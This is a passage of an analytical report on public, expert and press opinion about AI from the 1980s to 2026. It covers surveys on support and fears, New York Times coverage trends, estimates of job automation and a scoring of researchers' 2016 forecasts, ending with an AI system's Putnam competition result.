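Zhang and Dafoe gave their respondents a short definition of AI and five examples of existing uses, such as translation or diagnosing disease, before asking whether they supported its development. Forty-one percent supported it, 22 percent opposed it, 28 percent were neutral, and 10 percent did not know. This is modest support, given that respondents had just read examples of useful AI. Eighty-two percent agreed that the technology needed careful management, and only 6 percent disagreed.

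Other American polls gave very different impressions. In a Gallup and Northeastern University poll published in 2018, 77 percent expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on how people live and work over the next ten years, while 23 percent expected a negative one. Monmouth University asked in 2015 whether AI would do more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts of each. When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question, 9 percent chose more good, 41 percent more harm and 46 percent equal amounts. Monmouth called these results "largely unchanged" from 2015.

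Gallup apparently offered no middle answer, since its percentages add up to 100, but this can account for only part of the difference. Even if everyone who told Monmouth "equal amounts" had counted as positive, the total would have been only 55 percent. The rest probably arose because Gallup asked about everyday life in the next ten years, while Monmouth asked about society as a whole with no time limit. Americans could look forward to better phones and cars while doubting that AI would be good for society in the end.

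In the 2015 Monmouth poll, 44 percent were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race, and 55 percent were not. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* reported that, in a March 2016 poll in Britain for the British Science Association, 36 percent saw AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Business Insider quoted the association's chair, David Willetts, as saying that innovators needed to listen to the public's fears. In 2016 the television programme *60 Minutes* and *Vanity Fair* asked Americans whether every device with AI should have an "off button". CBS News reported that 68 percent thought this a good idea, while 15 percent thought it pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on.

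People could say yes to such questions without worrying much in daily life. Zhang and Dafoe therefore asked each respondent to rate five risks from a list of fifteen, including cyber attacks, extreme weather and weapons of mass destruction, by likelihood within ten years and by severity. Respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less severe risks. They thought it about as severe as a failure to deal with climate change, but less probable.

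Support for AI rose with income and education. It was 59 percent among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33 percent among those below $30,000. Among college graduates it was 57 percent, compared with 29 percent among people with no more than a high-school education. Women were less enthusiastic than men in both America and Europe. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that the less enthusiastic groups were more exposed to automation at work. An earlier analysis by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had found that women, people with little education and people on low incomes held jobs at higher risk of automation.

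The best evidence from Asia is from the end of the decade. Zhang reports that in a 2019 survey of more than 150,000 people in 142 countries, 59 percent of East Asian respondents thought AI would mostly help society and 11 percent thought it would mostly do harm. Even in Latin America and the Caribbean, the most wary region, the figures were 49 and 26 percent. In the eight-country survey of 2018, 14 percent of South Koreans described AI in worried terms, compared with 30 percent of respondents in the United States and 31 percent in France. AI researchers who had studied in Asia also expected human-level machines earlier than their colleagues did, though an early forecast does not imply a favourable opinion. Gnambs and Appel found no conclusive evidence for the popular belief that the Japanese love robots, and in one comparison Australians were more positive than the Japanese.

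### How a named use changed the answer

People were much less favourable towards robots when pollsters described one doing a particular job. In the 2012 Eurobarometer, only 23 percent of Europeans had a negative view of robots, yet 60 percent wanted to ban them from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people (Wachsmuth, *Robots Like Me*, 2018). In a British survey the following year, 67 percent were positive about robots in general, but 90 percent were uncomfortable with the idea of one looking after their children or elderly parents.

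Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* reports that Britons supported some uses of robots in a 2012 Eurobarometer survey. They wanted robots to have priority in military and security work (64 percent), manufacturing (57 percent), space exploration (45 percent) and search and rescue (36 percent). Apart from care, they most often wanted robots banned from education and healthcare (30 percent each). "Military and security" also includes bomb disposal, which may explain the high support in a decade of campaigns against killer robots.

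Gnambs and Appel tracked how comfortable Europeans would be with four specific uses, on a scale from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 9 (totally comfortable):

| Use | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot providing services and company to elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| A robot performing a medical operation on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
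| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Every average in 2017 was below the middle of the scale, though the same people's general opinion of robots was above it. One explanation is that people asked about robots in general think of a factory or a rescue mission, where a robot takes a risk in place of a person, whereas in an operating theatre or a driverless car they would take the risk themselves. In 2014, somewhat more Europeans were also happy for a driverless vehicle to carry goods (42 percent) than to ride in one (35 percent).

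Americans were divided about driverless cars too. *European Perceptions of Autonomous and Robotized Cars* (Fortunati, Lugano and Manganelli, 2019) cites a 2014 Pew Research Center poll in which 48 percent said they would ride in one and 50 percent said they would not. *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017) reports Pew's survey of 4,135 American adults that May. Many expected automation to change their lives considerably, but most were reluctant to accept driverless cars or robot carers. About twice as many were worried about robots at work as were enthusiastic.

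Public support also depended on who would use the technology. In a 2019 British survey on face recognition, 70 percent supported its use in criminal investigations, 7 percent its use by supermarkets to track shoppers, and 4 percent its use by employers to assess job candidates. Since the technology is essentially the same in all three cases, these answers probably reflect how much people trust the police, shops and employers more than what they think of AI.

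Even when polls asked about the same use of robots, the answers could depend heavily on the wording. In the 2016 British Science Association poll, 49 percent wanted robots to help care for elderly and disabled people. Three years earlier, 90 percent had been uncomfortable with robot care, but that question was about people's own children and parents, and a robot that helps a carer is less alarming than one that replaces the carer. Robohub called comparisons like this "very rough".

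### When the public expected human-level machines

The public expected human-level machines much sooner than researchers did. *High-level machine intelligence*, another chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report from the Center for the Governance of AI, defines such a machine as one able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each. The median respondent in 2018 put the chance of this at 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also combined everyone's answers by the method Grace and colleagues had used for researchers, which gave an even chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

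The researchers had considered a harder target, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but Zhang and Dafoe did not think this explained the gap. They pointed to a 2017 pilot survey, in which respondents gave a median chance of 44 percent that human-level AI would exist by 2027. The pilot is weak support, because it defined human-level AI as matching an average person, which is no stricter than the definition the public had been given. A 2019 survey of researchers is better evidence. It used a definition very close to the public's (doing more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker), and the researchers' date was 2060, still 34 years later than the public's.

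The form of the question does not explain the gap either. The public was asked for probabilities for fixed years, and asking researchers this way made their forecasts later. Technical education made only a small difference. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median chance of 50 percent by 2028. Toby Walsh also found a gap when he surveyed readers of a news article about AI, whose median date for an even chance was 2039, compared with 2061 for AI experts.

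Even so, the 54 percent may not be a forecast in the same sense as the researchers' answers. In the same survey, people's average answers implied that about eight of the fifteen global risks would happen within ten years, each seriously harming at least a tenth of the world's population. Few people can have expected that. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that respondents had tended to choose the middle option, a 40 to 60 percent chance. Someone with no idea when human-level machines will arrive may also say "fifty-fifty", and that answer is then counted as a confident prediction.

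Other polls found more caution. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* to the end of the human race, an article about an American poll, reports that 78 percent thought scientists would develop "full artificial intelligence" some day. But only 21 percent thought it very likely in their own lifetimes, and another 47 percent somewhat likely. In a 2015 online survey of 5,000 people, 70 percent expected driverless cars to have less than half of the market until at least 2050. That question was about sales, which can lag far behind what machines can do. Still, it is hard to believe that most people firmly expected human-level machines in the 2020s while expecting to still be driving themselves in the 2050s.

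Thirty-one percent of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents supported developing such machines, 27 percent were opposed, and most of the rest were neutral. Thirty-four percent expected the long-run effect on humanity to be harmful, including 12 percent who chose "extremely bad", for which the survey gave possible human extinction as the example. Just over a quarter expected a benefit, and 18 percent did not know.

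Zhang and Dafoe contrasted this with the researchers of 2016, who expected more good than harm. They put both groups on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), and the public averaged −0.17 and researchers 0.08, a difference of only a quarter of a point. The contrast was bigger for the best outcome. Researchers gave an extremely good result an average probability of 27 percent, while only 5 percent of the public chose it as what they expected. These are different measures, since members of the public had to pick one answer, while researchers could divide their probability among several.

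### What thirty years of *The New York Times* show

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how newspapers had portrayed AI to their readers. (Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had chaired the 2009 panel on AI's long-term future.) They collected more than three million articles that *The New York Times* had published between January 1986 and May 2016, and used software to extract more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

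Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read each paragraph separately. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, each on a five-point scale. They also ticked any of fifteen hopes and concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or a loss of human control. Fast and Horvitz averaged the ratings and dropped paragraphs that had little to do with AI. The workers agreed 97 percent of the time about relevance but only 70 percent about whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic, so the ratings of mood are less reliable.

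Fast and Horvitz then had to decide how many workers must tick a concern before it counted. They checked one concern, military uses of AI, by reading the paragraphs themselves:

| Votes required | Marked paragraphs that really expressed the concern | Genuine cases found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The last column makes the results look better than they were, because it leaves out any genuine case that all three workers missed. The researchers accepted a single worker's vote as enough, since many concerns were so rare that they did not want to lose real examples. Loss of control was recorded only 231 times in thirty years. If its error rate was the same as for military uses, about 44 of those were mistakes.

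The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the three decades. But by the end of the period, the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. Worries about ethics and jobs also became more common, as did hope for healthcare. Complaints that AI was making too little progress had peaked in 1988, at the start of an AI winter.

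Worry about AI can grow while optimism holds steady. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in one year and 2 of them mention loss of control. Later it publishes 400 in a year and the share has tripled to 6 percent, so 24 mention it. Most of the coverage can still be cheerful, but a regular reader now comes across the idea twice a month instead of twice a year.

The study covers only one serious American newspaper, so the "public perception" in its title goes too far. A paragraph could also be counted as expressing a worry when it only mentioned one. Fast and Horvitz noticed that recent articles marked "lack of progress" were often about past disappointments. To see whether the trend went beyond the *Times*, they trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control rose there too. This is some evidence that ordinary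 people were talking about the subject more, but Reddit users often discuss the news, so the two sources are not independent.

### How stories changed on the way to readers

In 2009 the *Times* reported on its front page that computer scientists "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" were debating whether to limit some research. The scientists were members of Horvitz's own panel. Their meeting was partly intended to reassure people, and their report was mostly sceptical about a loss of control. The debate was real, since the member who chaired the group on long-term control was seriously worried, but the article emphasised the scientists' alarm. Fast and Horvitz later quoted it as an example in their study of growing fear.

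Reports about public opinion could depart from the survey results in the same way. According to YouGov's headline, four in ten Americans under 30 thought AI would probably lead to the end of the human race. The article beneath it reported that 38 percent thought human life would be "at risk", a weaker belief. MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don’t trust anyone to do it* (2019) covered Zhang and Dafoe's survey and reported that Americans overwhelmingly agreed that AI should be regulated. In the survey, 82 percent had agreed that AI requires "careful management", which could mean either laws or good engineering.

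In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Britain's parliament, concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) quoted this along with a comment by Margaret Boden, a British pioneer of the study of AI, who thought the field was partly to blame. She wrote that overenthusiastic predictions by some AI professionals had "excited, and sometimes terrified, journalists and commentators".

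A 2018 Royal Society report on how stories portray AI found that fiction often gives intelligent machines human-like bodies. AI ethics specialists worried that such images would mislead people about the technology's risks and benefits. People who expect AI to look like a human-like robot may overlook, for example, a program that ranks job applications.

### What researchers thought the public got wrong

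The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers included a question about the most important public misunderstandings of AI. AI Impacts sorted the 74 written answers into categories, placing some in more than one.

| Misunderstanding | Answers |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far off general AI is at the current rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| Overestimating what AI can do now | 10 |
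| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Expecting people to become obsolete | 7 |
| Being too influenced by fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Being influenced by poor reporting | 5 |
| Wrongly equating intelligence with something else | 4 |
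| Other ignorance of AI | 4 |
| Underestimating risks to society as a whole | 2 |
| Overestimating the distance to human-level AI | 2 |
| Other | 12 |

Researchers complained most often that people thought AI was more advanced, or general AI nearer, than it was. Zhang and Dafoe's survey supports the complaint about general AI, if the researchers' own forecasts were right. Polls also support the complaint that people imagine AI as human-like. But the list has no separate category for people's failure to notice the AI they were already using, which was one of the clearest errors in the polls. Most Americans, for example, did not recognize that Google Translate used AI.

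Researchers themselves disagreed about some items. Stuart Russell thought machines could come into conflict with people, and most respondents who read his argument took the problem seriously. A member of the public who shared his worry had not obviously misunderstood anything.

### Did films and newspapers cause the fear?

Only twelve mentions on the researchers' list were of fiction or poor reporting, but panels and officials often blamed them. That explanation is plausible, since the three most common ways of learning about AI in the eight-country survey of 2018 were social media, television reports and commentary, and films or television shows. People who get their idea of AI from films will probably picture something like a film robot, as many did. This explains the picture but not any fear of AI, because people can imagine a robot without being afraid of it.

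The timing makes newspapers an unlikely source of the public's pessimism about AI. In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans the question that Monmouth University repeated in 2015. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to do more harm than good, and 20 percent expected more good than harm. The *Times* seldom mentioned AI then, and its articles on the subject seldom raised the loss of control. By 2015 AI and the loss of control came up much more often in the paper, but Monmouth found opinion only "slightly more pessimistic". Films are harder to rule out, because *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and fiction could have kept people equally nervous in both decades.

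In Europe, opinion worsened most on robots at work. Europeans became slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons between 2012 and 2017, and with driverless cars between 2014 and 2017. Frightening stories about machines running out of control were therefore probably not the main cause, since they should also have made people less comfortable with machines that their lives would depend on. People also had the most practical reason to worry about robots at work. Gnambs and Appel thought that news reports about robots taking jobs might have contributed, and most of the drop came after 2014, when such reports were common. But they said they could not determine causes from their data, partly because each survey questioned different people.

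The differences between social groups also suggest that the threat to jobs affected opinion more than films did. Support was lowest among people with low incomes and little education, whose jobs were most exposed, and there is no obvious reason to think they had seen more films about robots. The evidence on age is mixed. In the YouGov poll, 38 percent of under-30s but only 17 percent of over-65s thought AI would put human life at risk, which could reflect what young people watch and read. But in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, young adults were more supportive of AI than middle-aged people.

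None of these polls properly tested whether stories about AI caused the public's fear of it. That would require randomly assigning people to read or watch different stories, or questioning the same people repeatedly and recording what they had seen. Even if films did cause the fear, that would not make it unreasonable. Researchers surveyed in 2016, who knew the technology far better than the public did, gave human-level machines a median 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

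## Did economists, technologists and the public expect AI to take jobs?

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation. Much of the argument about AI and work in the 2010s was about this estimate. Many people took it as a forecast of mass unemployment, although Frey and Osborne had not made one.

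### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) used O\*NET, an American government database that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and asked whether the best computer-controlled equipment could do all of each occupation's tasks, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 for yes and 0 for no, and labelled only those they felt most confident about.

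They then needed estimates for another 632 occupations. They expected machines to struggle with three kinds of work: handling objects in cluttered or awkward places, coming up with original ideas, and dealing with people. Nine of O\*NET's ratings measured these demands, among them finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. Frey and Osborne fitted a model that turned an occupation's nine ratings, x, into a single score f(x), and the score into a probability:

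P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of 2 gives 88 percent. The simplest version of the model calculates the score as a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne used a more flexible version, in which one rating may matter only when another is high enough.

To test the model, they trained it on half of the 70 labels, compared its predictions with the other half, and repeated this for a hundred random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the test could not show that they were correct, because nobody yet knew which occupations machines could take over. The test also covered only clear cases, because the labellers had left out the occupations they were unsure about,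 and the model then scored those too.

In the last step, Frey and Osborne counted every worker in an occupation with a probability of at least 70 percent as being at high risk. This put 47 percent of employment at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. If half of a country's workers were in an occupation with a probability of 71 percent and the other half in one with 69 percent, the method would put 50 percent of employment at high risk, though the two occupations would be almost equally exposed.

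The high-risk group included most workers in transport, office support and factory production, as well as cashiers and telemarketers. Managers, teachers, doctors, scientists and artists were mostly at low risk. Paralegals were at high risk, but lawyers were not. Occupations at greater risk generally paid less and employed fewer graduates.

Frey and Osborne wrote that machines might be able to do these jobs "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also did not count the new jobs that technology might create.

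### Tasks instead of occupations

The best-known reply came from three economists in Germany, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016). In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they objected that machines usually take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that people with the same job title often do quite different things. Using a survey in which workers described what they did, they estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. The average for 21 countries was also 9 percent, and national figures ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

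They used Frey and Osborne's probabilities instead of making a new assessment of the technology, and estimated how these related to the tasks that American workers reported and to facts such as their education and income. They then predicted a probability for each worker. A bookkeeper who worked alone could get a higher probability than one who spent the day with clients.

Bookkeeping illustrates the difference. Frey and Osborne gave it a 98 percent probability of automation, so they counted every bookkeeper as at high risk. But according to Arntz and colleagues, only 24 percent of bookkeepers worked with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne had put at 92 percent, the share was 4 percent.

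The cut-off explains much of the gap between the two estimates. Frey and Osborne had put most jobs near either end of the scale, while the task-based method moved many of them towards the middle. A job whose estimated risk drops from 90 to 65 percent no longer counts as high risk, though it is still at considerable risk. Some of this movement is probably statistical, since a regression's predictions almost always vary less than the numbers being predicted. A later OECD paper had a similar pattern. It put 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries at high risk and described a further 32 percent as "quite" vulnerable, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018).

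Arntz and colleagues were right that occupations are a crude unit of analysis, but contact with other people does not always make a job hard to automate. Cashiers meet customers all day, but Frey and Osborne had argued that such work needs little social intelligence. A shop can also rearrange a job so that customers do part of it.

Arntz and colleagues added that even their 9 percent figure was not a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and cheaper production creates demand for labour elsewhere. They expected few jobs to disappear overall, but thought that people with little education would bear most of the burden of adjusting.

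### What economists thought

Economists had long dismissed fears of technological unemployment as the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do. AAAS's *Will the Workplace of Tomorrow Have Any Workers?* (2014), the programme note for a session at a scientific meeting, observed that this consensus had begun to weaken.

In February 2014 the University of Chicago's Initiative on Global Markets (2014) put two statements to its panel of senior economists at leading American universities. Of the 45 members, 34 agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States, and one disagreed. Nancy Stokey of Chicago commented that if automation had reduced employment over two centuries, "almost no one would be working anymore". The panel was divided over whether information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant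 median wages, with 15 members agreeing, nine disagreeing and 13 uncertain.

In September 2017, the Chicago panel considered whether robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment in rich countries if job training and labour market institutions stayed as they were. Potts, in *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'*, reports that American economists leaned towards seeing robots and AI as substitutes for workers. Australian economists, who answered a version about their own country the next month, generally disagreed.

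The panelists' comments, published by the Clark Center, which now hosts the panel, help explain why the question was hard. David Autor of MIT had seen no evidence that this time was different. Richard Thaler of Chicago rejected the premise, asking why people would create tools that nobody learned to use. Robert Shimer, also of Chicago, expected some workers to earn less or leave the labour force, but did not expect unemployment to rise. The distinction matters because people who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed.

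The panel also considered whether the gains from robots and AI would be large enough that they could be used to compensate the workers who lost out. Several members stressed the word "could" and doubted that governments would pay. When the centre polled American economists again in May 2026, they were still rather unsure how AI would affect employment, according to Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

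### What technologists thought

People who worked with technology were almost evenly split. In Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), 48 percent of the 1,896 people who answered an online question expected AI and robots to displace more jobs than they created by 2025, and 52 percent did not.

Pew and Elon University invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public, and these figures describe only those who chose to reply. Only 19 percent of respondents called themselves research scientists and 8 percent technology developers or administrators, while a third gave their main interest as "other". Respondents also had to choose one of the answers offered. John Markoff, a *New York Times* science writer, complained that these left out the one he thought correct, that the outcome was too hard to predict.

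People in the majority had different reasons for their answer. Vint Cerf of Google argued that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and that somebody would have to make and service the new machines. David Clark of MIT doubted that devices would be truly autonomous within twelve years, which did not rule out heavy job losses after 2025. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, expected machines to reduce the amount of work, but thought a shorter working week would leave the number of jobs unchanged.

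On the other side, Tom Standage of *The Economist* thought the speed and reach of the change were new. Earlier revolutions had given people longer to retrain and mostly moved them from one kind of unskilled work to another, whereas AI also threatened skilled workers such as legal clerks. Justin Reich of Harvard was not sure that jobs would disappear, but expected those that remained to be less secure and worse paid. Many people on both sides thought schools were preparing students for the wrong economy.

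### The White House report of December 2016

On 20 December 2016, the Executive Office of the President published the Obama administration's second AI report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. It cited estimates that 9 to 47 percent of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two, and did not choose between the high and low figures. For comparison, it noted that shrinking or closing businesses destroyed about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses added slightly more.

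That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a cook whose restaurant closes can look for work in another kitchen, but a driver whose whole occupation disappears has to learn a different trade. The officials recognised this and wrote that much would depend on how fast the losses came and how concentrated they were. They also cited research on American workers who had lost their jobs through events such as plant closures. Ten or more years later, these workers still earned at least 10 percent less than before.

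The officials were more confident about who would suffer. Using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, they charted the median probability of automation as 83 percent for jobs paying under $20 an hour, 31 percent for jobs paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent for jobs paying more. In the text, they described the same figures as shares of jobs under pressure. Citing the task-based study, they reported that 44 percent of Americans who had not finished high school had highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

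Their most detailed estimate was for driving. They looked at six groups of drivers, who held about 3.7 million jobs, and estimated the share of jobs in each group that self-driving vehicles might replace or substantially change. For heavy truck drivers the share was 80 to 100 percent. For school bus drivers it was 30 to 40 percent, because somebody would still have to look after the children. The total was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, not counting any new ones, and the officials warned that the change might take decades.

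They recommended investing in AI, educating people for new kinds of work, and helping workers through the transition with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance. They saw no reason to slow AI down, since American productivity growth had fallen from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1 percent in the decade after 2005. In a short section, they considered the possibility that machines would replace most human labour, but called it speculative. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a summary released the same day, said that specific predictions were impossible and that policymakers should prepare for a range of outcomes.

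### Other people's jobs

The American public was more pessimistic than the technologists. In a Gallup and Northeastern University survey published in 2018, 73 percent thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, though most respondents also expected its overall effect on their lives to be positive.

Yet most people thought their own job was safe. In a Pew poll published in March 2016, 65 percent of Americans expected robots and computers to take over much of the work done by people within fifty years, but 80 percent of workers expected their own job to still exist in its current form then. In Pew's 2017 survey, only 30 percent of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that machines would do their job within their lifetimes. In a survey cited by Arntz and colleagues, 13 percent of German employees thought a machine was likely to replace them, although a study using Frey and Osborne's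 method had put 59 percent of German jobs at risk.

These beliefs can be consistent, since machines could do much of the world's work by taking over some tasks in every job while most jobs survived. But if machines eliminated half of all jobs, at most half of workers could be right to expect theirs to last. Scott Alexander suggested that AI researchers had faith in their own job because people know the difficulties of their own work best, and this may apply to workers in general. Workers know what they do all day, which Frey and Osborne's method largely ignored, but they may know little about what machines can do.

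Public opinion had also become less certain. GovAI's *Trend across time*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report on their 2018 survey, compares responses to the statement that automation and AI will create more jobs than they destroy with responses to an older version about computers and factory automation. Since 2003, the share who agreed had fallen by 12 percentage points and the share who did not know had risen by 18, while the share who disagreed was about the same. Part of the change may come from the new wording, since AI could affect more kinds of work than factory machines, and from differences in how the surveys questioned people.

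### Walsh's survey of experts and readers

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure depended heavily on how a small group had labelled 70 occupations. He asked many more people to judge whether each of those occupations was likely to be at risk of automation within two decades.

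Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, Walsh surveyed three groups: 200 authors at two leading AI conferences, 101 roboticists (authors at a major robotics conference or fellows of a professional society), and 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site written largely by academics. Walsh also asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, using the 2012–13 poll's looser definition of a machine that matches a typical person in most professions.

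| | AI experts | Roboticists | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of the 70 occupations at risk | 31.1 | 29.0 | 36.5 |
| Median number at risk | 33 | 29 | 37 |
| Median year for a 10 percent chance of HLMI | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| Median year for a 50 percent chance | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| Median year for a 90 percent chance | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The figures for occupations come from only 473 of the readers. Frey and Osborne's group had labelled 37 occupations as automatable, which matched the readers' median and was more than either group of experts chose. The gap between readers and experts was too large to be chance, unlike the gap between the AI experts and the roboticists. People who expected HLMI later generally thought fewer occupations were at risk.

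The readers are a poor stand-in for the general public. Eighty-five percent of the site's readers had a degree, and 40 percent earned at least $100,000 a year. They had also just read an article about a program that beat top poker players and about Frey and Osborne's study. Either topic could have made them expect more automation, so their agreement with the original labels only weakly supports those labels.

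The experts' medians of 2109 and 2118 are also less exact than they look. The last year on the questionnaire was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so these medians depend on how Walsh treated those two answers. The dates for even odds do not have this problem. The AI experts' date, 2061, was eleven years later than the one the most-cited authors had given in 2013, although the definition was the same.

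Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared. The experts' dates for HLMI support this better than their views on jobs do. AI experts expected HLMI 22 years later than readers did, but listed only about five fewer occupations as at risk in the next two decades. They still rated 44 percent of the 70 occupations as at risk. This does not mean that they considered 44 percent of all jobs at risk, because the 70 were picked for being easy to classify, and Walsh did not rerun Frey and Osborne's model with the experts' labels to see how far the 47 percent would fall.

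## How have the predictions of 2016 turned out?

When Grace and colleagues published their 2016 survey, they noted that researchers expected machines to reach many of its milestones within ten years, so people would eventually be able to check how reliable the experts' forecasts were. Levermore published the first thorough check, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, in March 2023. He judged that machines had reached ten of the 32 milestones by that February, and estimated that the researchers' forecasts had implied about nine.

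### The check in 2023

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. If pᵢ is the forecast for milestone i, and oᵢ is 1 if machines reached it and 0 if they did not, the score for n milestones is

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. The researchers had named the years by which each task would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. Levermore looked at which of these years fell within five and a half years of the survey, and usually rounded down. Telephone banking, for example, had even odds after six years, so he counted it as a 10 percent forecast. The whole score then comes from four kinds of result:

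| Forecast | Outcome | Milestones | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Not reached | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 10 percent | Reached | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 50 percent | Either | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90 percent | Reached | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The costs add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. (Another version of the post gives 0.19, but the forecasts and verdicts in Levermore's table produce 0.21.)

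Levermore thought the researchers had done fairly well. Their score would have been worse, at 0.27 or 0.29, if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times as soon. He also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got 0.31, which suggested that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. But they had only a rough idea of the order. His 0.31 came from a single unlucky shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. Someone who gave every milestone a 31 percent chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody in 2016 knew that 31 percent was the right figure.

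Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Machines had succeeded at tasks that the researchers gave a 10 percent chance, including writing simple Python code, transcribing noisy speech and answering open-ended questions. They had failed at four of the seven tasks given a 50 percent chance: StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, and learning Atari games in twenty minutes.

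He admitted that his judgments were somewhat subjective, and was 90 percent confident that the true number of milestones reached was between 7 and 15. He thought people should trust the researchers' longer forecasts slightly more because of the result, and put slightly less trust in estimates more than 1.5 times earlier or later than those forecasts. But he had found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

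### Mathematics

The survey's ten-year forecast period ended in May and June 2026. Two of the lowest forecasts were about mathematics. Researchers who were asked for probabilities gave machines a 5 percent chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition by then, and the same chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals.

For eight years, these forecasts seemed likely to hold. According to *FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems meant to be solvable only by top human experts.

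The Putnam is an annual competition for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems in two three-hour sessions. On 6 December 2025 the company Axiom received the problems from an official proctor as each session began and gave them to its system, AxiomProver. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved eight problems within the exam time and the other four later. AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the result did not depend on a marker's leniency. One problem that nearly all of Axiom's own mathematicians had failed to solve took the system five hours. Another took 518 minutes, longer than the whole exam, and its proof was 2,054 lines long.

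A perfect paper is at least as good as any student's, but the system solved only eight problems in six hours, so a student who solved nine in that time would have beaten it. The 2016 question did not mention a time limit, so it is fair to say that machines reached this milestone. They reached it about 24 years before 2050, the year by which researchers had given it a 50% chance.

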